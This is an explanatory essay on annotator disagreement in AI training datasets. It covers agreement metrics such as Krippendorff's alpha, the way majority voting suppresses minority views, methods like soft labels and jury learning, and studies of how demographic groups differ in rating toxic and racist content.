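# What disagreement between groups of annotators shows about whose views a dataset holds

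## What is annotator disagreement, and why would anyone compare groups?

Many of the datasets that developers use to train and test AI systems consist of human judgements, such as whether a comment is offensive, whether a chatbot's reply is safe, or what an image shows. The people who make these judgements are called annotators, and each thing they judge is an item. Annotator disagreement occurs when two or more annotators judge the same item differently. Because a dataset usually has to give one answer per item, developers have long treated disagreement as a defect to remove before release. Some researchers now also treat it as evidence about the annotators, and ask whether people of different gender, age, ethnicity or country judge the same material in systematically different ways.

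### How a labelled dataset is made

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes the recommended annotation process and compares it with what 591 publications introducing text datasets reported. In this process, a team first decides what the labels are for and picks items that resemble the material the finished system will process. It then writes an annotation scheme (the list of permitted labels) and guidelines that explain when each label applies, and tests both in a small pilot.

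Teams then recruit annotators, who may be volunteers, domain experts, contractors or crowdworkers (people who take on small paid tasks through an online platform). Some teams train them or make them pass a test. The people who end up annotating form the annotator pool, which may not resemble the target population, the people whose judgements the dataset should represent. Annotators work through the items in batches. An annotation is one annotator's judgement of one item, and Klie and colleagues recommend collecting at least two for every item. Managers check each batch and, if the results look poor, revise the guidelines, retrain annotators or drop them.

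The last step is to combine an item's annotations into one aggregated label. An expert can decide each item by hand, or a statistical model can give more weight to annotators who seem reliable. Majority voting, which picks the most frequent annotation, is simpler. Among the publications to which this step applied, Klie and colleagues found majority voting in 34 per cent and statistical weighting in 1 per cent, while 46 per cent did not make the method clear. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 in *The Consensus Trap* and still describe majority voting as standard practice. Majority voting discards the less frequent annotations, and any minority view with them. Groups can be compared afterwards only if the dataset is disaggregated, meaning that it keeps every annotator's own judgements.

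Munir and colleagues also describe a newer arrangement, in which a model proposes the label and a person confirms or corrects it. People tend to accept a plausible suggestion, so annotators who work this way may well disagree less, but perhaps only because they all saw the same suggestion.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement is noise, meaning variation from slips, inattention, misunderstanding or random answering. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. Annotators this inconsistent will differ from one another even if they share every belief. Noise is also hard to spot. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators explained their labels for 500 items, then checked their own and one another's explanations. Errors often turned up among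 what had looked like reasonable differences.

Other disagreement comes from the item being labelled. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked people to read medical sentences and name the relation between two marked terms. In one sentence, antibiotics were described as the first-line treatment for typhus, and everyone chose "treats". Another sentence was about the shortage of antibiotics during the Second World War, when DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but this isn't stated directly, and annotators were split between "treats" and "prevents".

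The guidelines can be at fault too. In the same project, annotators had to distinguish "cause", meaning that one thing is strictly sufficient for another, from "side effect", meaning that a condition may arise from a drug. They disagreed about which label applied to a sentence about patients who showed signs of fibrosis after receiving gadolinium agents. Most experts could not tell from the text either. More careful annotators would not have solved the problem, because the guidelines required a distinction that the sentence did not contain enough information to make.

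Finally, annotators bring different values and experience. Munir and colleagues describe a study by Patton and colleagues of Twitter posts from vulnerable populations in Chicago, in which community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. Munir and colleagues attribute this to a protective attitude towards the community. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, predict, but do not measure, a disagreement that depends more on belief. They expect wide agreement that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is a factual statement, but disagreement along geographic and demographic lines over whether an invented sentence that pities some men and ends "Bless them!" counts as evaluative religious speech.

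Experience can also lead annotators to the wrong answer. Aroyo and Welty found that medical experts marked a causal relation between haemophilia and a joint disease in a sentence that did not express one, because they knew the relation was real. Lay annotators read the sentence more literally and did not mark the relation. So even when two groups differ consistently, one may be right, at least if the task is narrow enough.

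All of these disagreements look the same in the data file, where one annotator has entered a 1 and another a 0. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides the sources of annotation problems slightly differently, into error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity, because problems that look the same need different remedies. Retraining may fix inattention, and a better annotation scheme may settle how to label the gadolinium sentence. But retraining the Chicago students to match the residents, or the residents to match the students, would mean deciding whose reading of the posts should count.

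### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two people who tick boxes at random will agree some of the time, and if one answer is much more common than the other they will agree most of the time. A raw percentage of matches therefore tells a reader rather little. Chance-corrected scores set the disagreement that actually occurred against the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, which came out of the analysis of media content, is the most flexible of the common ones:

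α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the annotations were unrelated to the items. When annotators agree perfectly, Dₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. When they disagree as much as expected by chance, Dₒ/Dₑ is 1 and alpha is 0.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which two annotators, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. Both choose 0 on five items and 1 on one item. They disagree on the other four, with only Owen choosing 1 on three of them and only Meg choosing 1 on one.

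Meg and Owen differ on four items out of ten, so Dₒ = 4/10 = 0.40. Dₑ is the probability that two annotations drawn at random from all twenty (fourteen 0s and six 1s), without replacement, will differ. This is (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19) = 168/380, or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095. Alpha is close to zero because Meg and Owen agree on 60 per cent of the items, only slightly more often than two random draws would match (about 56 per cent).

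The formula works with any number of annotators and with missing annotations, which matters in crowdsourcing because hardly anyone annotates every item. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale a 1 against a 5 counts more than a 1 against a 2. In another of Krippendorff's examples, with four annotators, the same annotations score 0.743 if the values are treated as category names and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. Fleiss' kappa, a related score, also gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it requires the same number of annotations for every item.

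Krippendorff accepts an alpha of 0.8 or more as reliable and allows tentative conclusions from 0.667 upwards. On another widely quoted scale, by Landis and Koch, values between 0.21 and 0.40 count as "fair". Klie and colleagues point out that these boundaries are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation. They add that a high score shows only that the process is reliable, meaning that other annotators would probably produce similar labels.

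Annotators can agree with one another and still miss the concept the labels are meant to capture. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA team that worked hard to reach high agreement when sorting television programmes by violence. The team succeeded, but its scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Pay can have a similar effect. According to Munir and colleagues, crowdworkers who fear that a requester will reject their work and withhold payment try to guess what the requester wants instead of giving their own judgement. A high alpha among such workers would partly measure how well they guess.

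### From error to information

Aroyo and Welty made the best-known early case for keeping disagreement. They listed seven "myths" of annotation, beginning with the beliefs that every item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad, and concluded from their own experience that "disagreement is not noise but signal". Another myth is that detailed guidelines help. One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations are static, so they had to treat a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky comes somewhere to escape the chaos of the nation's capital as placing her in the capital. Rules like this raise agreement only by forcing annotators to give answers they may not believe.

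Aroyo and Welty's alternative, crowd truth, records how many annotators chose each relation for each sentence. In their experiments, the pattern of counts stabilized at about fifteen annotators per sentence. The counts show which sentences are vague and which labels people confuse, and they also help to identify poor work. Aroyo and Welty marked annotators as low quality only if they repeatedly disagreed with the crowd and also generally agreed with no other annotator. This rule is sensible, but it depends on who is recruited, because an annotator who often disagrees with the crowd may be marked as low quality simply because nobody else from their community was recruited.

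Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, drew together work from several fields that had separately reached similar conclusions, and proposed the name "human label variation" for plausible differences in annotation. Plank avoids "disagreement" because the word suggests that the competing views cannot all hold. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention. Plank accepts that a single true label makes sense for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?", since people largely agree, but it often does not for "Is this comment toxic?" Plank therefore urges dataset makers to release individual annotations, even if only for a small part of the data, with background information about the annotators where responsible. Plank describes telling errors from legitimate variation in practice as an open challenge.

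### Why compare groups?

Researchers can treat disagreement as information without comparing groups. Aroyo and Welty, for example, added up everyone's annotations as one crowd. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), by Denton, Díaz and colleagues at Google, recommends that dataset developers "consider analyzing systematic disagreements between annotators of different sociodemographic groups" to better understand how the data represent diverse perspectives. Systematic disagreements here are differences that consistently go with some property of the annotators, beyond what chance would produce.

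Crowdsourcing platforms treat workers as interchangeable, which makes sense if any competent person would give the same annotation. Denton and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Different communities can interpret a subjective task differently, and many annotator pools are demographically skewed, so one community's interpretation may dominate the labels without anyone intending it. Denton and colleagues concede that relevant experience does not always follow demographic lines, and they do not say which statistic to use or how large a difference should worry a developer.

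In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), a largely overlapping team, turned the advice into a proposed set of questions for developers to answer and publish with a dataset. The questions cover each stage from the wording of the task to later maintenance. Developers say whether they have reason to believe that annotators' sociodemographic characteristics affected the annotations, and whether the annotator pool includes the communities that a model trained on the data may affect. They also explain how they define and assess quality, whether they studied patterns of disagreement and what they found, whether they looked for the sources of that disagreement, and how individual annotations relate to the released labels. *CrowdWorkSheets* still lists comparing groups as a point to consider, and adds that the comparison would help later users of the data. But a developer could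 answer the question about disagreement patterns without comparing groups.

Díaz and colleagues also filled in an example sheet for a hypothetical dataset of 20,000 English-language tweets, rated for toxicity on a four-point scale by people with direct experience of online harassment. The imagined developers discard 12 per cent of the data after attention and consistency checks, and Fleiss' kappa for the rest is only 0.25. When they break the annotations down by demographics, however, they find many groups whose members agree well with each other but differ significantly from the majority opinion.

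The two findings are compatible because kappa averages over pairs of annotators, so pairs from different groups can lower it even when pairs from the same group nearly always match. But the example is hypothetical, including the 0.25, and the sheet gives no figure for agreement within any group. The imagined developers had also excluded anyone who failed to call certain tweets toxic, so they had ruled out some views before they looked for differences.

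They conclude from the pattern that the low kappa is not a problem of data quality. That answer combines two easily confused claims. The first is that disagreement between groups reveals whose views a dataset holds, and the second is that it measures the dataset's quality. In their recommendation, Denton and colleagues promise only a better understanding of representation, although elsewhere they say that attention to annotators' backgrounds has value for data quality too. A developer could accept the claim about views and reject the one about quality, because knowing that women and men split over a set of comments does not settle whether the split counts for or against the dataset.

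## What happens to a minority view when judgements are combined?

Disagreement between groups can reveal whose views a dataset holds because combining annotations keeps some views and drops others. Under majority voting, the loss is easy to calculate, and a minority view determines a much smaller share of the labels than its share of the annotators. A view held by a fifth of the annotator pool may determine a twentieth of the labels, or practically none.

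### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose that 20 per cent of a large pool would call a certain kind of comment offensive and the other 80 per cent would not. Nobody is careless. For each comment the developer draws n annotators at random and takes the majority. The number of minority annotators drawn, X, follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If 20 per cent of the annotator pool holds the minority view and five annotators are drawn at random, that view becomes the majority label only when at least three of the five hold it. The chances of drawing exactly three, four and five such annotators are 5.12, 0.64 and 0.03 per cent, which total about 5.8 per cent. The chance of drawing none is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

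| Annotators per item | No minority annotator drawn | Drawn but outvoted | Minority view becomes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 38% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 61% | 5.8% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.04% |

If 20 per cent of annotators hold a minority view, increasing the panel from five annotators to 25 makes it almost certain that someone with that view sees the comment, and also that the majority outvotes them. The label becomes more stable, since a second panel of 25 would nearly always give the same answer, but it does not become more inclusive. The minority view decides a proportional 20 per cent of labels only when each comment has a single annotator and there is no vote.

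Developers like majority voting because it makes minority judgements rarer in the final labels. If the 20 per cent are mistakes, so that each annotator independently gets an item wrong one time in five, then five annotators cut the error rate from 20 to 5.8 per cent and 25 annotators cut it to 0.04 per cent. The calculation is the same whether the 20 per cent are mistakes or views. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts treating annotators as imperfect instruments that measure a true answer with treating them as voters, whose judgements have to be combined by some defensible rule. Majority voting is a good way to average out the errors of instruments, but if annotators are voters, it is a winner-takes-all election repeated on every item, and the same people can lose every time.

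If a statistical model gives more weight to annotators who agree with the others, the minority view will win even less often. Munir and colleagues criticise such models for wrongly treating differences of view as error.

Real groups are rarely unanimous, but the same effect occurs when their members disagree. Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of the pool, and 70 per cent of its members call a comment offensive, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. A random annotator then has a 30 per cent chance of calling it offensive. A majority of five random annotators would label it offensive 16 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 would do so 1.7 per cent of the time. If all five annotators came from the group, the figure would be 84 per cent.

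Majority voting often discards annotations. In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, three annotators marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found disagreement on 48.7 per cent of the training posts, so for nearly half of them the label doesn't reflect at least one of the three annotations. In the test set, 42.6 per cent of the disputed posts were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The paper's title implies that the losing votes express values, but HateXplain has no demographic information about its annotators, and Muhumuza and colleagues concede that a 2–1 split could come from one person misreading a post.

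### Whose judgements the label matches

Finding out whether the same annotators are repeatedly outvoted requires comparing each annotator's labels with the final ones. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, made this comparison for the eight yes-or-no tasks in three datasets.

| Dataset | What annotators decided | Items | Annotators | Annotations |
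|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Hate speech or not | 27,665 | 18 | 86,529 |
| Sentiment | Positive or negative (converted from a five-point scale) | 14,071 | 1,481 | 59,240 |
| Emotion | Whether anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise is present (six tasks) | 58,011 | 82 | 211,225 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues defined the majority label as the one that at least half of an item's annotators had chosen. They then calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's annotations and the majority labels on the same items. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance and is interpreted like alpha.

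If the majority label represented everyone about equally well, these scores would bunch together. They did for joy and, to some extent, for sadness. But for disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators scored below 0.3, and for sentiment, more than 450 of the 1,481 had similarly low agreement. If anything, the scores overstate agreement, because each annotator's own vote helped to decide the label and the average item had only three or four votes. However, the sentiment annotators judged only 40 items each on average, so any one person's kappa is rough, and Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that people who misunderstood the task will also score low.

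Their comparison of groups uses only the sentiment data, where annotators had described their own backgrounds. They dropped groups with fewer than 50 members, which excluded, among others, two Middle Eastern annotators, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander annotators and one non-binary annotator. They then ran three analyses of variance, which test whether group averages differ by more than would be expected from the spread within the groups.

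- **Race:** The groups differed significantly (F(2, 2387) = 3.77, p = 0.02). White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 (standard deviation 0.26) and Black annotators 0.37 (standard deviation 0.27), and a follow-up test found this gap significant (p = 0.03). Prabhakaran and colleagues report no significant gap between Asian annotators and either group.
- **Political affiliation:** Moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38. The differences were not significant.
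- **Gender:** The difference between men and women was not significant.

The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator agrees with the label more than a randomly chosen White annotator does about 45 per cent of the time. The evidence for the gap is also weaker than the p-value suggests. A standard correction for running three tests would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the p-value for race is slightly above that. The figure 2,387 also implies that the test used 2,390 scores, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, and Prabhakaran and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their finding about race is therefore tentative, though their finding that majority labels fit some individuals much better than others is solid.

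If a larger study confirmed this finding, the sentiment labels would be closer to White annotators' judgements than to Black annotators' judgements, but it would not follow that White annotators had judged sentiment correctly or that Black annotators had judged it wrongly. An annotator's agreement with the label depends on who else was in the pool, so it cannot show who is right. In the earlier 80/20 example with five annotators per item, the label would match a majority member's own annotation 97 per cent of the time and a minority member's 18 per cent of the time. If the proportions of the two groups were reversed, the two figures would swap, even though nobody had changed their mind.

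Kappa also doesn't show the direction in which a group disagrees with the labels. A group whose judgements are positive more often than the labels can have the same score as a group whose judgements are positive less often. A non-significant result for gender therefore doesn't show that men and women read the texts alike.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied how demographic groups disagreed with the overall majority in DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that annotators judged for safety. They took a majority vote within each group and fitted a short list of rules that predicted its verdicts, then did the same for the overall majority. Most groups had rules of their own that picked out conversations the group called unsafe and the overall majority called safe. These rules captured fewer of the disagreements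 for women, white annotators, Gen Z and the college-educated, who were the largest groups in their categories and had rules more like the majority's. But the rules could only be reasons to call a conversation unsafe, so the method would miss a group that was outvoted because its view was more permissive.

### Keeping more than one label

A developer can preserve minority views in several ways. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of release: a single label per item, the distribution of labels, anonymous individual annotations, and individual annotations with information about the annotators' backgrounds.

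A distribution, often called a soft label, records what share of annotators chose each answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), an account of a competition in predicting disagreement, includes an item where this preserves a split. Four annotators rated how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" mean the same, from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. There is no majority, and the average, 1.25, suggests a weak agreement in meaning that no annotator reported. The distribution keeps both the negative and the positive ratings. It also becomes more precise as annotators are added. In the 80/20 example, the recorded minority share is right on average at any panel size, and its standard deviation falls from 18 percentage points with five annotators to 8 with 25.

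A distribution of judgements doesn't show who dissented. Ten items with an 80/20 split look the same whether one group lost all ten votes or different people lost each time. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object that a developer who has to make a decision needs to know who disagrees and why, and a percentage shows neither. Counting votes also hides doubt, since a 60/40 split can come from two groups that are each certain or from ten people who all hesitated. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* includes the option of asking annotators for probabilities instead, though this is more work for each annotator.

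Anonymous individual annotations show whether the same person is repeatedly outvoted, and they let a developer look for groups of like-minded annotators without knowing anyone's background. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree and gives each item one label per cluster. Its weakness is that it sets the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotations that any item has. If the least-annotated item has three annotations, the method produces three clusters, regardless of how many like-minded groups there are.

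Keeping each annotator's labels does not help minority views if a later step merges the labels again. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of a language model on HateXplain. The first used majority labels, the second used label distributions, and the third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators. On disputed posts, 29, 31 and 31 per cent of the versions' predictions, respectively, matched a minority annotator. The third version could in principle have learnt each person's view, but it averaged all 106 outputs into one answer, which Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge can suppress minority predictions.

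A developer with background information on the annotators can publish one label per group, which shows directly that, say, women as a group called a comment offensive and men did not. But each label is now decided by a majority vote within the group, so if 30 per cent of a group disagree with the rest, the label omits their view, just as a single label for all annotators omitted the group's. Some groups will also have too few annotators on each item. If five annotators are drawn at random per item, a group that makes up 20 per cent of the pool has no member on a third of the items and exactly one on another 41 per cent, so that one person's opinion would become the group label. The developer has to recruit by group or estimate what is missing. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions in which language models predict a group's overall opinion better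 than individual members of the group do, partly because the models' answers vary less. These predictions may fill gaps in the group labels, but even an accurate estimate of the overall opinion leaves out the group's dissenters.

Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could link annotators' background information to other data and recover private facts such as sexual orientation. Prabhakaran and colleagues, like Plank, recommend releasing background information only where developers can do so responsibly.

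### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues propose jury learning, a method that still produces one label but requires the developer to specify whose views that label represents. They demonstrated it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280.

The method first trains a model to predict how each annotator would rate an unrated comment, based on the text and the annotator's past ratings and groups. The developer then chooses the make-up of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any background. The system draws matching annotators at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this 100 times and reports the median result, along with how often juries of the same make-up would have reached a different decision.

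The jury model predicted individual annotators' ratings much more accurately than a standard model trained on aggregated labels, reducing the average error from 0.90 to 0.61 points on the 0–4 scale. A version given only the annotators' groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. The standard model's error also varied more between groups. It was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the jury model.

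Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed sixteen of them. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original dataset, whose annotators were 74 per cent White, and they changed 13.6 per cent of toxic-or-not decisions on average. That figure compares the jury model with the standard model, and switching models would probably have changed some decisions whatever the jury, because the jury model was more accurate even at predicting the average rating of ten actual annotators (an error of 0.27 against 0.41).

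A minority's power depends on the rule for combining the twelve ratings as well as on how many seats it has. In this experiment, a comment counted as toxic if the average rating was at least 1. Three jurors who rate a comment 4 therefore prevail over nine who rate it 0, because the average is exactly 1. Under a majority vote the same three would lose, so a developer who gave a minority three seats would be giving it almost no power.

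Jury learning makes it visible whose views a developer has chosen, but it doesn't ensure that the developer chooses well. Gordon and colleagues say that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. The "jurors" are predictions of how people who once rated other comments would rate a new one. The dataset therefore limits who can be on the jury. Some moderators asked for combinations of race, gender and politics that too few annotators matched, and a group with no annotators cannot be represented at all.

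### Testing a model against particular people

All of these methods need a different test from scoring against the majority label, which gives a perfect score to a model that reproduces every majority verdict, even on items where a given annotator disagreed. The 2025 LeWiDi competition therefore set two tasks, predicting the distribution of labels for an item and predicting each named annotator's answer. The best language-model system gained a lot from examples of an annotator's earlier answers and almost nothing from demographic information, although nationality and ethnicity did help one smaller model. Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether a system could predict the answers of new annotators.

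The *PERSEVAL* framework (Lo, Casola and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) addresses this by separating the annotators who supply training data from the "users" on whom the model is tested. Each test case pairs a text with a person, and the correct answer is that person's annotation of the text. The model receives either the person's traits, such as gender and generation, or only an identification number. In some versions it also receives a few of that person's annotations of other texts, which it needs if it has only the number.

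The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's positive answers that were right with the share of actual positives it found. PERSEVAL calculates F1 over all pairs, and then separately for each user, each text and each trait before averaging. The user-level average stops a few prolific people from dominating the result. Knowing people's traits does not reliably help a model predict their judgements. On DICES, a fine-tuned model scored 0.31 at user level with no information about the users, 0.39 with their traits, and 0.42 with a few of their annotations instead. On a dataset about irony, the same additions slightly lowered the score, from 0.54 to 0.53 and 0.52 respectively.

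The trait scores are the most relevant to whose views a model reproduces, but Lo and colleagues average them within each attribute. They report a single figure for gender, so a reader can't tell whether the model was closer to women or to men. A developer would need to report the groups separately, as Gordon and colleagues did for Black and Asian annotators.

Even separate scores for each group can miss the people who are hardest to predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual annotations on 46 datasets. The more often an annotator's annotations differed from other people's on the same items, the worse the algorithms predicted that annotator. Having contributed fewer annotations made no significant difference. Some of these people may have answered at random, which nobody could predict. But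 for those with a consistent minority view, keeping every annotation in the dataset was not enough for the models to represent their views as accurately as the majority's.

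## On which tasks do groups disagree, and about what?

A group can be repeatedly outvoted only if it judges the material differently from everyone else, and on many tasks it does not. Researchers have found clear differences over racist posts, smaller ones over harm in generated images and over toxic comments in general, and almost none between men and women on several ordinary language tasks. The differences are of two kinds, and studies that compare only average ratings can miss one of them.

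### Stricter overall, or different about particular items

Suppose three groups rate the same four items for harm on a scale from 0 to 4. Group A's average ratings are 0, 1, 2 and 3, group B's are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and group C's are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Group B is stricter than group A, rating every item one point higher, but it ranks the items in the same order. Group C has the same overall average as group A (1.5), but it rates every item differently and ranks them in the opposite order.

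A group's rating of an item can be split into three parts:

r(g, i) = m(i) + s(g) + d(g, i)

Here r(g, i) is group g's average rating of item i, and m(i) is the item's average across all groups. The group's strictness, s(g), is the same for every item. The remainder, d(g, i), is the item-specific difference, which averages to zero over the items.

Differences in strictness are easier to correct than differences in ranking. If a developer calls an item harmful when its rating is at least 2, group A flags the last two items and group B the last three. Raising group B's cut-off to 3 makes the two groups agree. No cut-off will reconcile groups A and C, since C's most harmful item is A's least harmful one. A developer who compared only the groups' averages would see that B differs from A but not that C does.

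### Racist posts, dialect and swearing

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, give the clearest evidence that differences between groups depend on the item being rated. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were harmless posts in African American English (a set of dialects common among, but not limited to, Black speakers), and five contained swearing that insulted no group. The annotators also answered questions about their politics and about seven attitudes, including traditionalism and racist beliefs (measured as denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities).

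The table shows how some of these traits correlated with annotators' average ratings of each kind of post. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one means annotators with more of the trait tended to give lower ratings.

| Trait | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | not significant |
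| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | not significant | 0.25 |

Conservative annotators rated the anti-Black posts lower than liberals did and the swearing higher. A difference in overall strictness alone cannot explain this, because it would have moved both ratings in the same direction.

The result for African American English is much weaker. A correlation of 0.09 is close to zero, even if it is statistically significant in a sample this large. Sap and colleagues found somewhat firmer evidence in a second study, in which 173 annotators rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The gap was widest on posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, so some conservative annotators may have been reacting to that word rather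 than to the dialect.

Annotators' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and White annotators rated them 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. Sap and colleagues had expected White annotators to find African American English more offensive than Black annotators did, but the difference (0.14 standard deviations) was not significant. Only about 83 of the 641 annotators were Black, so the 95 per cent interval around 0.14 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, and the study could have missed a gap as large as the one it found for the anti-Black posts.

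In the first study, 59 per cent of annotators were liberal and 29 per cent conservative, so a majority label would under-represent the conservative view that the anti-Black posts were less racist and the swearing more offensive. The second study assigned two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators to each post, so an objection that only the Black annotators shared would be outvoted four to two.

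Scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, may match the ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs more closely than the ratings of those low in them. In what Sap and colleagues call a pilot study, the scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the first group's racism ratings and at 0.17 with the second group's. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

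Other research on race has mixed results. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes a fairly small study by Larimore and colleagues (2021) in which White and non-White annotators rated tweets differently, especially tweets about police brutality, antiracist politics or empowering history. Labels from a mostly White pool would under-represent non-White annotators' views on those topics in particular. But according to PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong?*, a Harvard study by Martinez suggests that racial categories may not predict shared views on racism. People of all backgrounds tended to find tweets with more aggressive language more racist, and individual characteristics explained part of the remaining disagreement.

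### Toxic comments in general

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues collected the ratings that Gordon and colleagues later used for jury learning. All 17,280 annotators lived in the United States, and the comments came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Annotators disagreed to some degree on 85 per cent of the comments. That figure would be lower for ordinary comments, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately included many with Perspective API scores in the range where people disagree most.

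They then modelled how often each annotator rated a comment at least "moderately toxic", the middle of the five possible ratings, holding the annotator's other traits constant, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds are the chance of flagging a comment divided by the chance of not flagging it, so a group that flags 20 per cent of comments has odds of 0.25. A second group with an odds ratio of 1.64 relative to the first has odds of 0.41, so it flags 29 per cent.

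Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ annotators as for everyone else. The odds ratio was 1.84 for people who considered religion very important compared with those who considered it unimportant, 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic content, and 1.33 for parents. Annotators aged 18 to 24 were a little stricter than those aged 35 to 44 (1.24). Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority made less difference (1.13), and conservatives did not differ significantly from liberals (1.02).

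All of these figures measure strictness, meaning how many comments a person flagged, regardless of which ones. Very religious annotators and LGBTQ+ annotators could therefore both be strict while objecting to quite different comments. The result for politics is the most misleading if read as agreement. Sap and colleagues found that conservatives rated some kinds of post higher than liberals did and other kinds lower. In a mixed collection, these differences could cancel out and leave an odds ratio near 1.

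A majority label for these comments would be too permissive for several groups. LGBTQ+ people were 16 per cent of the annotators and the very religious 31 per cent, so neither group could usually decide the label alone. Changing a classifier's threshold can correct some of this. Kumar and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each demographic group, using an existing classifier's scores, and accuracy improved by 22 per cent. Choosing a threshold for each individual improved it by 86 per cent, so much of the difference in strictness is between people in the same group.

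### Comments about annotators' own communities

Goyal and colleagues designed their study around the idea that people judge comments about their own community differently than outsiders do. They recruited three separate pools of annotators in the United States, aged 18 to 35. One identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Five annotators from each pool judged each of 25,500 comments from news sites, making 382,500 annotations in all. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither.

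The table gives the odds that each community's pool applied a label, relative to the control pool. The last two columns show how often a pool's average rating of a comment was at least one point above or below the control pool's.

| Label | LGBTQ odds ratio | African American odds ratio | Gap of a point or more, LGBTQ | Gap of a point or more, African American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) | 12.5% | 12.4% |
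| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The African American pool was no stricter about toxicity than the control pool, as measured by the odds ratio, but the two pools' ratings differed by at least a point on one comment in eight. These gaps ran about equally in both directions, so they nearly cancelled out in the average. Differences in strictness were largest for threats, but very few comments had large gaps in their threat ratings.

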